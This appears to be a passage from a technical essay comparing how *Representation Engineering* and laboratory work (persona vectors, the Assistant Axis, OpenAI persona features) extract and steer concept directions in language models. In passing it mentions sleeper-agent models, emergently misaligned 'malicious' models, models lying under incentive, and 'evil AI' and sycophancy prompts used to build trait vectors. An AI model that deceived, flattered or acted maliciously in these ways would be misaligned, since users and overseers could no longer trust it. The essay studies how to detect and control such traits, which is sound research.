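Anthropic's recent work comes closest to the top-down column of the 2023 table. Its announcement of the Assistant Axis asks readers to think of a chatbot as a character. A model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training puts one of them, the Assistant, "center stage". The researchers began with whole roles and looked for structure among them, which is a top-down procedure. Yet Anthropic describes the result as a step towards "mechanistically understanding and controlling" a model's character,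 which applies a word from the bottom-up column to a top-down subject.

The emotion paper is a better test because Olah is one of its authors and it appeared in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its research on circuits. In a summary for general readers, Sofroniew and colleagues defend using "the vocabulary of human psychology" for a model's representations and discuss how to give models a "healthier psychology". Zou and colleagues stated a very similar goal in the 2023 paper. They wanted "to change the AI's psychology" so that developers could avoid "psychopathic" systems and build ones with compassionate empathy.

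Zou and colleagues arrive at this psychological language by starting from emergence and neuroscience, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues start from training. A model that has to predict what people write next benefits from representing their emotions, and it may use the same representations when it plays the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues say their interpretation is shaped by Shanahan and colleagues' proposal that dialogue systems are best understood as playing roles. Because they document this other source, the psychological language they share with *Representation Engineering* is poor evidence that their work descends from it.

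The Anthropic team also hasn't adopted the view that circuits are the wrong place to look. It attributes the effects of later training mainly to changes in how circuits connect concepts, and it praises another study of emotion, which traced individual neurons and attention heads, for its "mechanistic depth". Concept directions at Anthropic therefore look like a practical tool used alongside circuit research. The team chose to work at a psychological level because its subject was psychological.

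### Which words travelled

The 2023 paper's most distinctive terms are rare in the laboratories' work. "Reading vector", "tomography", "representation engineering" and "top-down" do not appear in Anthropic's announcement of the Assistant Axis or in the emotion paper's survey of earlier research. In that survey, Sofroniew and colleagues describe Zou and colleagues' work as a broad investigation of "linear representations". The table compares the terms.

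| Term in *Representation Engineering* | Use or nearest equivalent in laboratory work |
|---|---|
| Representation engineering | Wang and colleagues at OpenAI use the term for a class of simpler techniques |
| Linear artificial tomography | Anthropic's sleeper-agent post names it as a related method by others |
| Reading vector | "Emotion vector" (Sofroniew and colleagues); "Assistant Axis" (Anthropic); "steering vector" (Nanda and colleagues) |
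| Representation reading | "Emotion probe" (Sofroniew and colleagues) |
| Representation control | "Steering" (all three); "activation capping" (Anthropic) |

Laboratory publications do use two of the terms, but as names for other people's methods. No laboratory in the comparison calls its own direction a reading vector. Independent accounts of the August 2025 work refer to "persona vectors", and "steering vector" was in use at least a year before the paper by Zou and colleagues. Anthropic's announcement and the 2023 paper both contain the phrase "neural activity", but that is an ordinary neuroscience term, so the overlap is only in wording.

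"Reading vector" may have failed to spread because it names only one use of a direction. Sofroniew and colleagues use "emotion vector" as the general term and sometimes switch to "emotion probe" when they measure activations along the vector. That leaves "steering" as the term for the other use.

OpenAI's preferred word, "feature", comes from the circuits tradition, in which researchers describe a network as features connected by understandable algorithms. The word is ambiguous because, as Williams and colleagues note, researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for the property in the world that it represents. A "persona feature" could be a list of numbers or a character trait. The term "emotion vector" avoids this ambiguity because it can only mean the list of numbers.

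## Designing the prompts

To find a concept direction, a laboratory first needs activations in which the concept varies. It gets them by choosing what the model reads and what the model has to do with it. Zou and colleagues call this designing the stimulus and the task, and it is the first of the three steps of LAT. The stimulus is a piece of text, such as a statement or a short scenario, and the rest of the prompt sets the task.

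*Representation Engineering* uses one kind of prompt for concepts and another for functions. A concept here is something a model can recognise in a text, such as truth or risk. A function is something a model does, such as lying or seeking power.

### Asking for a judgement

With the concept template, researchers ask the model to judge a text. The general form starts with "Consider the amount of [concept] in the following", gives the text, and ends with "The amount of [concept] is". By default, the researchers record the activation at the last token, where the model has read the whole text and is about to state an amount. Because the template already directs the model to the concept, Zou and colleagues can use unlabelled texts. They see this as an advantage for concepts that a model might one day judge better than the people labelling the data.

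*Representation Engineering* tested its template by leaving it out. The test used pairs of scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgement tasks, in which one scenario has greater utility (roughly, it leaves the person better off). The template for this task asks about "happiness". Accuracy fell greatly when LLaMA-2-Chat-13B received the bare scenarios instead. This is probably because a bare scenario ends with a full stop, where the model only has to predict how the text continues and does not have to sum up how happy anyone is. The test covers one concept in one model, so the template may matter less elsewhere.

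The choice of stimulus made less difference in another of their experiments, where five suitable examples in the right template did as well as fifty. They computed truthfulness directions from three sources: fifty questions from a science benchmark, five examples that LLaMA-2-Chat-13B had written, and six standard example questions to which the same model had added false answers. Averaged over three model sizes, the directions scored 56.8%, 60.6% and 60.7% respectively on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

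The template also has a drawback. Its last token comes just before the model's answer, so a direction computed there may partly capture the word the model is about to produce. In a relevant experiment on the utility task, Zou and colleagues added a remark suggesting a random answer. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model's last-token reading fell from 79.2% to 67.8%. The reading at the word "happiness", a few tokens earlier, fell only from 76.5% to 74.6%. The accuracy of the model's stated answers fell most, from 80.3% to 57.7%. The suggestion therefore affected the last-token reading, though less than it affected the stated answers.

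### Telling the model to act a part

The function template contains an instruction to behave in a certain way. For honesty, it begins "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the contrasting version replaces "an honest person" with "a dishonest person". For power-seeking, the model has to say what it wants to do while playing "an ambitious, power-seeking" person in one version and "a docile, power-aversive" one in the other. A third pair contrasts a highly moral person with a highly immoral one. Zou and colleagues use this template only with chat models, which have learned to follow instructions.

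The text after the instruction is the same in both versions. For honesty, it consists entirely of true statements from a dataset by Azaria and Mitchell, so the "dishonest" half of the data shows a supposedly dishonest person telling the truth. The contrast still captures what the model is set to do next, because Zou and colleagues cut each statement off after every token in turn. After the fragment "The capital of France is", for example, the model is about to produce "Paris" under the honest instruction and perhaps "Rome" under the dishonest one.

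Zou and colleagues tried both templates for morality and power. They recommend the concept template for monitoring how a model judges a situation, but found the function template better at tracking the model's own inclination to act immorally or seek power. Character traits are inclinations of this kind, so a laboratory following the paper would have started with the function template to find trait directions.

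### Prompts written by another model

For persona vectors, the researchers supply only a trait's name and a short description. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then writes pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before a conversation begins. For "evil", one might be "You are an evil AI" and its partner "You are a helpful AI". Claude also writes 40 neutral questions, such as one asking the model's view on how animals should be treated. The model under study writes ten responses to each question under each system prompt. The researchers then average the activations separately for responses that showed the trait and responses that did not. In the animal example, one response wished the animals suffering and death, while the other recommended kindness.

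Lu and colleagues followed a similar plan for the Assistant Axis, but their roles have no opposites. They drew up 275 roles with Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote five system prompts for each. A programmer prompt, for instance, might ask for someone who loves debugging. Every role answered the same 240 questions, including one about people who take credit for others' work, so each role produced 1,200 responses. The default assistant answered the same questions under four neutral prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no system prompt.

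A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged how fully each response played the role. Lu and colleagues discarded responses that did not play it. They separated those that played it fully from those in which the first model still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. A robot prompt could therefore yield two directions, "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", if each had at least ten responses.

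They also repeated the work with 240 traits, and say they used the pipeline of Chen and colleagues for this. They prompted Claude for five pairs of instructions per trait. The negative instruction in each pair had to call for the opposite behaviour, not just leave out the trait. In the example pair for "impolite", one instruction calls for "impolite or harsh" responses and the other for "polite and respectful" ones. The questions could not openly ask for the trait.

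*Representation Engineering* also used some model-written text in its prompts. GPT-3.5 wrote the scenarios for risk, probability and monetary value, following instructions to vary them, for example from very risky to not risky. People wrote the templates that presented these scenarios for judgment.

| | LAT with the function template | Persona vectors | Assistant Axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the instructions | Researchers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
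| Contrast | Two opposite characters | A trait and its opposite | The default assistant and 275 roles |
| Text that supplies the activations | The same fixed text on both sides | The model's own responses | The model's own responses |
| Filter | None | Whether the response shows the trait | How fully the response plays the role |

The choice of prompt writer seems to matter least. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality control with the same kind of pipeline, used different models to write the contrasting prompts and applied the resulting vectors to LLaMA-3-8B. Results on a personality benchmark stayed strong even when small open models wrote the prompts.

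A method that uses the model's own responses works only if the model can write them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looks for persona vectors at successive stages of a model's initial training. Its method cannot detect vectors that form before the model can write fluently. Fixed text avoids this limit, but the model's own responses are closer to what a developer wants to monitor.

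### Sycophancy in both designs

*Representation Engineering* contains no prompts for computing a sycophancy direction, but its templates are easy to adapt. The concept version might begin "Consider the amount of sycophancy in the following reply". One stimulus could be "Your poem is a masterpiece, and no editor could improve it", and another could be "Your poem has two strong images, but the ending is rushed". Each prompt would end with the unfinished sentence "The amount of sycophancy in the reply is".

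The question stays the same here, while the replies differ in sycophancy and in everything that goes with it. Averaging over many examples largely removes accidental differences, such as the subject of the poem, but it doesn't remove praise, because flattering replies nearly always contain it. The resulting direction could therefore represent praise, unless the researcher also includes replies that sincerely praise good work.

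The function version would pair "Pretend you're a sycophantic person giving feedback" with "Pretend you're a candid person giving feedback". The same reply follows both instructions, cut off after each token. One cutoff, for example, comes after "Your poem is", where the next word could be "brilliant" or "uneven". Because the reply text is identical in both prompts, its tone and length can't differ, and any difference in the model's processing comes from the instruction.

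For the automated pipeline, the researcher would enter a description, such as the example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, "excessive agreeableness and flattery". The writing model might then produce the instruction "Agree with the user and praise their work, whatever its quality" and the opposite instruction, "Give the user your honest assessment, even if it is unwelcome". One question might be "I've rewritten my novel in the second person. Does that sound like a good idea?" The model under study answers under both instructions, and a judge removes candid answers given under the flattering instruction and flattering answers given under the honest one.

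This design holds the questions constant but lets the responses vary freely. Flattering answers may be longer, use more exclamation marks and contain fewer suggestions, and the mean difference includes all of that.

Filtering responses can add another difference between the two groups. If the model refuses to flatter anyone about a medical decision, the medical questions disappear from the flattering group but remain in the candid one, and the direction then slightly reflects medical content. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which studies traits such as altruism in strategic games, prevents this by filtering responses in pairs. It keeps a pair only if the judge scores the positive response at least 50 out of 100 and the negative one below 50, so any question removed from one group is also removed from the other.

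Contrastive activation addition uses a third design. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes its standard format as a question with the answer already attached. For sycophancy, a user might say that they oppose a new tax and ask whether it is a good idea, with "No" attached in one copy and "Yes" in the other. Researchers record the activation at the answer. The two copies differ by a single token, and neither includes an instruction to play a character.

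### Instruction, role or disposition

The function template and the automated pipeline share a weakness, because both compute directions from instructed role-play. An actor can play a miser without becoming one. Similarly, the direction may represent the instruction in the prompt or the role the model is playing, rather than the disposition the developer cares about, which is the model's tendency to behave that way without being asked.

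Zou and colleagues report that their honesty vector reached over 90% accuracy on new examples where they told the model to be honest or dishonest. A vector that detected only the instruction would have done just as well. They therefore also looked at cases where the model had an incentive to lie but no instruction to, and its activations again differed between honest and dishonest answers. This is better evidence of a disposition, though it comes from a handful of scenarios. Their indicator for immorality was less convincing because it responded to the words "use the gun" even in harmless outputs, and they concede that it may not reliably track intent, "if one exists".

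Filtering the responses does not solve the problem and in one respect makes it worse, because it removes the cases that could show whether a direction follows the instruction or the behaviour. These are the cases where the two disagree, such as when a model told to be evil gives a kind answer or one told to be helpful gives a cruel one. In the remaining data, instruction and behaviour always agree, so no calculation on those data alone can separate them. One remedy would be to test the finished direction on the discarded responses. Another would be to delete the system prompt and have the model reread its response before recording the activations, although the response would still reflect the role.

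The Assistant Axis has a different form of this confound. In one half of the data the model plays a character, and in the other it has a neutral prompt or none, so the axis might measure role-playing in general. Anthropic found some support for this. When it steered models strongly away from the Assistant, they sometimes became theatrical and mystical whatever the prompt, which Anthropic suggests may be a shared behaviour at the extreme of "average role-playing". The confound is less of a problem here than it would be for a sycophancy direction, because the axis is meant to show departures from the Assistant.

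Two other results suggest that the axis captures more than the presence of an instruction. In the work on traits, both halves of each contrast contained an instruction, but the main dimension of variation still ran from traits expected of an assistant, such as calm and conscientious, to traits such as flippant and bitter. Simulated conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI were also enough to move the models away from the Assistant end.

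Lu and colleagues also gave the chat version's responses to the base version of Gemma 2, which had not been trained to act as an assistant. The leading dimension of variation among the roles was almost the same in both versions, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. They conclude that these dimensions probably exist before that training. The result also shows that the direction can be found in a model that did not write the responses. A role direction may therefore partly capture the ability to recognise a character in text, which a model needs to play the character but also uses when it only reads about one.

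### How directions change with the prompt

Researchers usually compute trait directions while the model is in its default assistant character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that these directions change when the model is prompted to adopt other personas, so they do not represent only the trait. The representation of a trait such as assertiveness differed materially between personas, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how steering changed the model's behaviour and in how well probes worked.

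The directions may contain some of the role along with the trait, or the trait itself may change with the role, as assertiveness in a drill sergeant differs from assertiveness in a nurse. It is hard to tell from the study which is right, because the personas were also induced by prompts. Either way, a probe built from the default assistant may become less reliable as the model moves away from that character, which is when a developer would need it most.

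The format of the prompt also has a large effect on the resulting direction. Braun and colleagues compared seven formats on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The formats differed in whether the answer was already attached, whether an instruction came first, and whether the prompt included five worked examples. Directions computed from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Chance cannot explain this spread, because directions computed from repeated samples of several hundred examples in the same format had cosine similarities above 0.99.

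A simple model shows how little two such directions may have in common. Suppose that each direction, of length one, consists of a part b that represents the behaviour and a part f that comes from the format, and that b and the two format parts are all perpendicular and of length one:

v₁ = s·b + √(1 − s²)·f₁

v₂ = s·b + √(1 − s²)·f₂

The cosine similarity of v₁ and v₂ is then s². When the similarity is 0.86, s is about 0.93, and the directions mostly represent the behaviour. When it is 0.07, s is about 0.26, and they mostly represent the format.

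All seven prompt formats shifted answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly the best. Steering was unreliable with every format, shifting answers to about a third of the test questions in the wrong direction. Success depended mainly on the behaviour being steered, since a behaviour that was hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others.

Surprisingly, nearly perpendicular directions can steer equally well. In the simple model, the small part they share would have to produce the whole effect. Another possibility is that several different directions influence the same behaviour and each format yields a different mixture of them. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, leans towards an explanation of this second kind, arguing that many behaviours have a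 non-linear representation, which a single direction can only approximate.

These experiments used one fairly old model and one-word answers. The laboratories average over long written responses, so the range of similarities may not be the same for their directions. The experiments still show that two directions with the same name can have little in common, and that successful steering is not enough to show that a direction represents only the trait it is named after.

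### What the laboratories took

The concept template had little influence on the work on character. For both persona vectors and the Assistant Axis, a separate judge model rates how far a response shows a trait or role. The researchers use only these ratings, whereas Zou and colleagues compute directions from activations recorded while a model makes such a judgement. Anthropic's other directions came from yes-or-no answers for the sleeper agents and short stories for emotions.

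It is harder to tell whether the contrast between opposite instructions was inherited. The function template is the closest precedent for instructing a chat model to be one kind of character and then its opposite, and alternatives existed, since earlier methods contrasted word pairs or true and false statements. But by 2023 people routinely asked chatbots to play characters, and doing so is the obvious way to get evil text from a model trained to be helpful.

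The details also differ. The laboratories put the instruction in a system prompt and let the model write its own responses, whereas Zou and colleagues used a user message and fixed text. The phrase "Pretend you're" does not appear among the example instructions that Lu and colleagues published. On this evidence, role-play contrasts are a common choice, though *Representation Engineering* is a plausible source for them.

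Contrastive activation addition is the other candidate, and outside accounts disagree about which method the lineage starts with. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits, credits both Rimsky and colleagues and Chen and colleagues for its contrastive method of extracting persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead credits *Representation Engineering* with showing that contrastive prompts can yield directions for high-level concepts. Contrastive activation addition normally uses prompts with answers attached, so it matches the averaging over many paired examples better than the acting instructions. The laboratories could easily have combined the two methods.

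The automated part of the pipeline has no counterpart in *Representation Engineering*, which uses no model to write the opposing instructions and no judge to check whether a response shows the trait. Within Anthropic's programme, however, the borrowing is documented, since Lu and colleagues acknowledge using the pipeline for their traits.

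## From activations to a direction

After writing the prompts, researchers using LAT run them through the model and record activations, then reduce those activations to a single direction. The laboratories also had to decide which tokens to read and how to combine the results, and their calculations differ from LAT's more clearly than their prompts do.

### Which tokens to read

A prompt of 50 tokens produces 50 activations at every layer, so researchers need a rule for choosing among them. For a concept, Zou and colleagues take the last token:

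A_c = {Rep(M, T_c(sᵢ))[−1] | sᵢ ∈ S}

Here S is the set of stimuli, T_c(sᵢ) is the concept template with stimulus sᵢ filled in, and [−1] selects the last token's activation. Each stimulus contributes one vector per layer. Researchers can instead use the activation at the token that names the concept. If the name splits into several tokens, as "truthfulness" does, they can use the most representative token or average their activations. On the utility task, the "happiness" token gave high accuracy in the middle layers, and the last token gave high accuracy in the middle and later layers.

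For a function, they take every token of the response:

A_f^± = {Rep(M, T_f^±(qᵢ, aᵢᵏ))[−1] | (qᵢ, aᵢ) ∈ S, 0 < k ≤ |aᵢ|}

The plus and minus signs mark the two opposite instructions, qᵢ is the rest of the user's message, and aᵢᵏ is the first k of the response's |aᵢ| tokens. A 30-token response gives 30 vectors under each instruction. Zou and colleagues reason that a model told to be honest has to apply honesty again for each token it produces.

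Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis also use all the response tokens. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the persona vectors pipeline averages over the tokens within each response first, so a long response counts for no more than a short one, whereas in LAT a long response contributes more vectors. The overlap is a common choice, since anyone studying how a model behaves would naturally read the response.

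### Pairs, differences and the first principal component

Zou and colleagues next divide the activations into pairs, typically between 5 and 128 of them. They subtract one member of each pair from the other and normalise the result, which usually means scaling it to length one so that a few large differences don't dominate:

D(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) = normalise(H(sᵢ) − H(sᵢ₊₁))

H(s) is the activation for stimulus s at the chosen token. Pairing works best when the two texts differ only in the concept, but Zou and colleagues found that random pairs were often good enough.

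They then apply PCA to the differences. If the differences are d₁ to dₙ and their average is d̄, PCA looks for the vector u of length one that maximises

(1/n) Σ (uᵀ(dᵢ − d̄))²

This is the variance of the differences along u. The u that maximises it is the first principal component, which Zou and colleagues call the reading vector, v. To score a new text, they normalise its activation with the values calculated during extraction and take the dot product with v.

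The subtraction of d̄ creates a difficulty. Suppose that every honest activation exceeds its dishonest partner by exactly the same vector. All the differences then equal their average, and after the subtraction nothing is left for PCA to find. For functions, Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing every other difference, so that the inputs to PCA are

{(−1)ⁱ(A_f⁺⁽ⁱ⁾ − A_f⁻⁽ⁱ⁾)}

Half the differences now point towards honesty and half away from it. Their average is therefore close to zero, and the component they had in common now varies between them. Concepts don't need this step because the order within an unlabelled pair is arbitrary, so the signs are already mixed.

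### When PCA finds the wrong direction

PCA looks for the largest variation, which need not be the concept. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per token, one reflecting honesty and the other something irrelevant, such as how formal the text is. Four pairs give these differences, honest minus dishonest:

(1, 3), (1, −3), (1, −3), (1, 3)

Their mean is (1, 0), which is the honesty direction. With alternating signs they become

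(−1, −3), (1, −3), (−1, 3), (1, 3)

The four differences average (0, 0). Their variance is 1 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second, so the first principal component is (0, 1), the formality direction. Normalising the differences would not help, because they all have the same length. This direction ranks the honest text higher in only two of the four pairs, and reversing it does no better.

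If the formality differences had been 0.5 instead of 3, their variance would have been 0.25 and PCA would have found (1, 0). In a simple case like this, PCA recovers the concept only if the concept varies more within the pairs than anything else does. Collecting more pairs doesn't change that, but it does improve the mean, as long as the irrelevant differences are random. After 100 pairs, formality differences of plus or minus 3 would typically leave about 0.3 in the average. With very few pairs, the mean can fail too. If three of the four formality differences had been positive, the mean would have been (1, 1.5).

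Zou and colleagues warn of this problem in an appendix, where they say that a small fraction of runs may do much worse than average because the sampled texts happen to share superficial features that "are captured by the first dimension of PCA". Their sets contain far fewer examples than an activation has numbers, which makes such coincidences more likely. When they drew science questions at random for 15 trials on TruthfulQA, the standard deviation in accuracy was between 3.6 and 4.6 percentage points, depending on model size.

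The function template reduces the risk because both members of a pair contain the same text. The risk is greater with random pairs of different texts. In the utility experiments, however, the first component accounted for much more of the variance than any other, so the concept was probably the main thing that varied.

### Where the labels come in

Zou and colleagues call LAT unsupervised, meaning that it does not need labels marking which texts are true or which scenarios are happy. Yet they use labels at two points, one of which is choosing the sign. PCA finds a line but does not determine which end is which, because the data has the same variance along v and −v. They therefore compare the scores with labels to find out which end of a truthfulness direction means "true".

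The other is the choice of layer. PCA gives a direction for every layer, and "Representation Engineering" chooses between them using a small labelled validation set. For TruthfulQA, the set was 25 science questions, five further model-written examples, or the same six example questions that had supplied the direction, depending on where the stimuli came from.

These are modest uses of labels. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B has 40 layers, so labels are needed only to select one of at most 80 candidates, whereas training a probe means using them to set thousands of numbers. The choice of layer still matters, because with the six example questions the model scored 54.2% at the layer chosen by validation and 64.2% at the layer that turned out to be best.

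The word "unsupervised" fits less well for functions. Zou and colleagues mean that their texts carry no labels for honesty, but they know which activations came from the honest instruction and which from the dishonest one, so the instruction serves as a label. Alternating the signs removes that information from the input to PCA, and the researchers then need it again to choose the direction's sign. They could have subtracted one group's average activation from the other's without any additional data.

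### The mean difference

That simpler calculation is the rule reported for persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives it as

v_ℓ = (1/|S⁺|) Σ a_ℓ⁽ⁱ⁾ − (1/|S⁻|) Σ a_ℓ⁽ʲ⁾

S⁺ is the set of responses that show the trait, S⁻ is the set of those that suppress it, and a_ℓ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the average activation of response i at layer ℓ. The rule does not require the responses to be paired, and the order of subtraction determines the vector's sign. The vector's length is the distance between the two averages, whereas a principal component always has length one. In this pipeline the researchers use the layer where steering has the strongest effect, while Zou and colleagues chose theirs by how well the concept could be read from it.

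Averaging over many responses largely removes accidental differences, though not those that regularly accompany the trait.

Zou and colleagues had tried the mean difference as well. They compared five ways of finding a utility direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B:

- Prompt difference subtracts the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love".
- PCA takes the direction of greatest variance in unlabelled texts.
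- K-means sorts unlabelled texts into two clusters and subtracts one centre from the other, which amounts to a mean difference with guessed labels.
- Mean difference uses the real labels.
- Logistic regression trains a classifier on the labels and uses its weights as the direction.

"Representation Engineering" compared utility directions found by five methods, testing how well each direction predicted utility, how well it steered the model's output, and how much removing it reduced the model's accuracy. The logistic regression direction predicted utility best but hardly changed the output. The prompt difference direction did well on the first two tests, but removing it had no noticeable effect on accuracy. The PCA and K-means directions had substantial effects in all three tests, and the mean difference direction performed best overall.

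The 2023 paper therefore included the laboratories' rule and evidence in its favour, but did not make it the default. Zou and colleagues presumably kept PCA because they wanted a method that could work without labels. The comparison covers one concept in one model, so it was hardly decisive.

The mean difference is a common choice. A researcher who read the representation engineering paper would have had a reason to choose it, but could also have taken the rule from contrastive activation addition or from Marks and Tegmark. LAT's distinctive steps are normalising the differences and alternating their signs, and neither appears in the published rules for persona vectors or the Assistant Axis. This is slight evidence that those rules did not come directly from LAT, though a laboratory could also have started from LAT and simplified it.

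### Later comparisons

Several groups have since compared the rules more systematically. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, offer a theoretical argument for the mean difference. They look for the single vector v that, when added to each negative activation h₋, brings it as close as possible to its positive partner h₊, and measure the remaining error as

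E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives v = E(h₊ − h₋), the mean difference. The proof is sound, but it assumes the goal is to minimise the squared distance between activations. A vector can minimise that distance without being the best at changing what the model writes.

Im and Li also tested the rules on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using the same layer and data for each. They used seven sets of two-choice questions, each on a behaviour such as refusal or wealth-seeking. The mean difference had the highest accuracy on all seven, averaging 75%, compared with 57% for a trained classifier and 53% for PCA of differences, the method they identify with *Representation Engineering*. On open-ended questions, the mean difference did best for four behaviours and the classifier for the other three.

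On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the right answer, steering with the mean difference lowered the average probability of that answer for every behaviour, by as much as 53 percentage points for survival instinct. The classifier's vector raised it for every behaviour. A vector that makes the right answer much more likely where the model was wrong can evidently make it less likely where the model was already right.

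The comparison with PCA is less informative than it looks. Im and Li's formula takes every difference as positive minus negative, without alternating signs. They object that PCA is undefined when all the differences are equal. This is true of their formula, but in LAT the reversed signs would let PCA recover the shared vector exactly. In the earlier example with formality differences of only 0.5, their version would still return the formality direction, because honesty doesn't vary when every difference is taken in the same order. If their code follows their formula, the low scores are for a weaker method than the one in the 2023 paper.

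Other researchers keep the mixed signs. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by plus or minus one at random before applying PCA. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, can either apply PCA directly to the differences or first subtract each pair's midpoint from both members. The second option includes each half-difference once with each sign, which has the same effect as alternating the signs.

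The largest of these comparisons is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested methods on two small Gemma 2 models with sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, another language model wrote responses that included it, and the Gemma model's ordinary responses served as the contrast. Each method had 144 examples to learn from. It then had to detect the concept in new text, including misleading cases that used a related word in another sense, and steer the model towards the concept. A judge model scored each steered response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. *AxBench* combined these scores with a harmonic mean, so a fluent response that ignored the concept scored poorly.

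Mean difference was among the best methods for detection. Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning, and most methods that alter activations did worse than both. A laboratory that wants a model to adopt a trait may therefore do better to prompt for it. Directions are still useful for measuring what is happening inside the model, which a prompt can't do.

*AxBench* includes only the final calculation of LAT. Wu and colleagues pool the activations from both groups of text and pair them at random, without using a template to ask about the concept. If the groups are about equal in size, roughly half the pairs come from within one group and carry no information about the difference between the groups. The mean difference has the advantage of using the labels. The comparison is fair for someone who has labelled text and wants a direction, but it doesn't test LAT with the prompts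 that Zou and colleagues considered essential.

The table shows how much the inputs to PCA vary between works that refer to the same method or a close relative.

| Work | Differences given to PCA | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, concepts | Between paired texts, unlabelled by default | Arbitrary |
| Zou and colleagues, functions | Between opposite instructions | Alternating |
| Im and Li | Positive minus negative | All the same |
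| *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* | Positive minus negative | Random |
| Wu and colleagues | Between random activations from both groups | Random |

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether the choice of rule matters for steering at all. It compares mean differences with principal components for several traits in a Llama and a Qwen model. The two vectors often pointed in different directions, but their effects on behaviour differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. For sentiment in the Llama model, the cosine similarity was −0.54, an angle of about 123 degrees, and the effects differed by 0.19 standard deviations.

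Equal effects are informative only if both vectors steer strongly, because two vectors that do almost nothing would also look equivalent. A negative similarity is also ambiguous when one vector is a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary until someone sets it. Even so, the result fits Braun and colleagues' finding that nearly perpendicular directions can steer about equally well, and conflicts with the wide gaps that Im and Li report.

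The mean difference has become the conventional way to construct a steering vector. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls it the most established method, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it as simple and well supported.

### Both rules in the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used PCA and the mean difference for separate purposes. They first computed an average activation for every role, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model because many roles had both a full and a partial version. They then subtracted the overall average and applied PCA to find the main ways the roles differ. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance, so a few dimensions describe hundreds of roles fairly well.

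The first component had much the same meaning in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between any two models. Later components were harder to interpret. In Qwen and Llama, the second seemed to run from collective beings, such as a hive, to individuals, but in Gemma it seemed to run from informal to systematic roles.

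Lu and colleagues then located the default assistant on this map. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, the assistant was only 0.03 from one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. The main difference among the characters therefore seemed to be how much they resembled the assistant.

They could have adopted the first component as the axis, but defined it by a mean difference:

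v_axis = h̄_assistant − h̄_roles

The second term averages only the role vectors for which the model fully played its part. The cosine similarity between the mean difference and the first component was above 0.60 at every layer. Two random directions in spaces of this size typically have a similarity of about ±0.01, so the match is close, though far from exact. The two vectors worked equally well for steering. Lu and colleagues recommend the mean difference because another model's first component might not correspond to the assistant.

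The worked example showed the same weakness in LAT. Lu and colleagues avoid it by using PCA for exploration and defining the direction with the contrast. Their PCA also compares average activations for whole characters, while LAT compares individual activations on texts that researchers have chosen to vary in one concept. Both works use PCA, which is common in many scientific fields, but they share little of the procedure around it.

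Some descriptions of the axis blur the distinction. Anthropic's announcement and the abstract of the January paper both call the leading component itself the "Assistant Axis." The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, where Lu and colleagues presented the work, refers only to an axis in the models' activation space.

The map also depends on which characters were included. A list with more characters like accountants and fewer like ghosts might have changed both the first component and the average that defines the axis. The components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat responses, and Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the rest reflects content and syntax.

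### OpenAI's persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a route that begins without a named concept or contrasting prompts. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation x as a sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The vector b is a constant, each dⱼ is a direction, and zⱼ is how strongly that direction is active on the current token. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, which researchers hope will make each direction stand for something recognisable. They call the individual units latents or features. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o, before any chat training, using text from its original training data. The autoencoder's directions were therefore available before the narrow training that made the model malicious.

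They then looked for latents whose activity had risen after that training, a method known as model diffing. The ranking can be written as

Δⱼ = (average zⱼ after training) − (average zⱼ before training)

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same approach. It averages over all tokens except those in the system prompt, which are fixed instructions and not the model's behaviour. It keeps the 200 latents with the largest increase in each subject area as possible causes of misalignment, and the 200 with the largest decrease as candidates for restoring good behaviour. It also sets up the comparison so that changes due only to the subject of the training data cancel out.

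Δⱼ is also a mean difference, but it compares two versions of a model rather than two kinds of prompt, and it is used to choose among existing directions rather than to create one. Subtracting means is too basic an operation to link the work to *Representation Engineering*.

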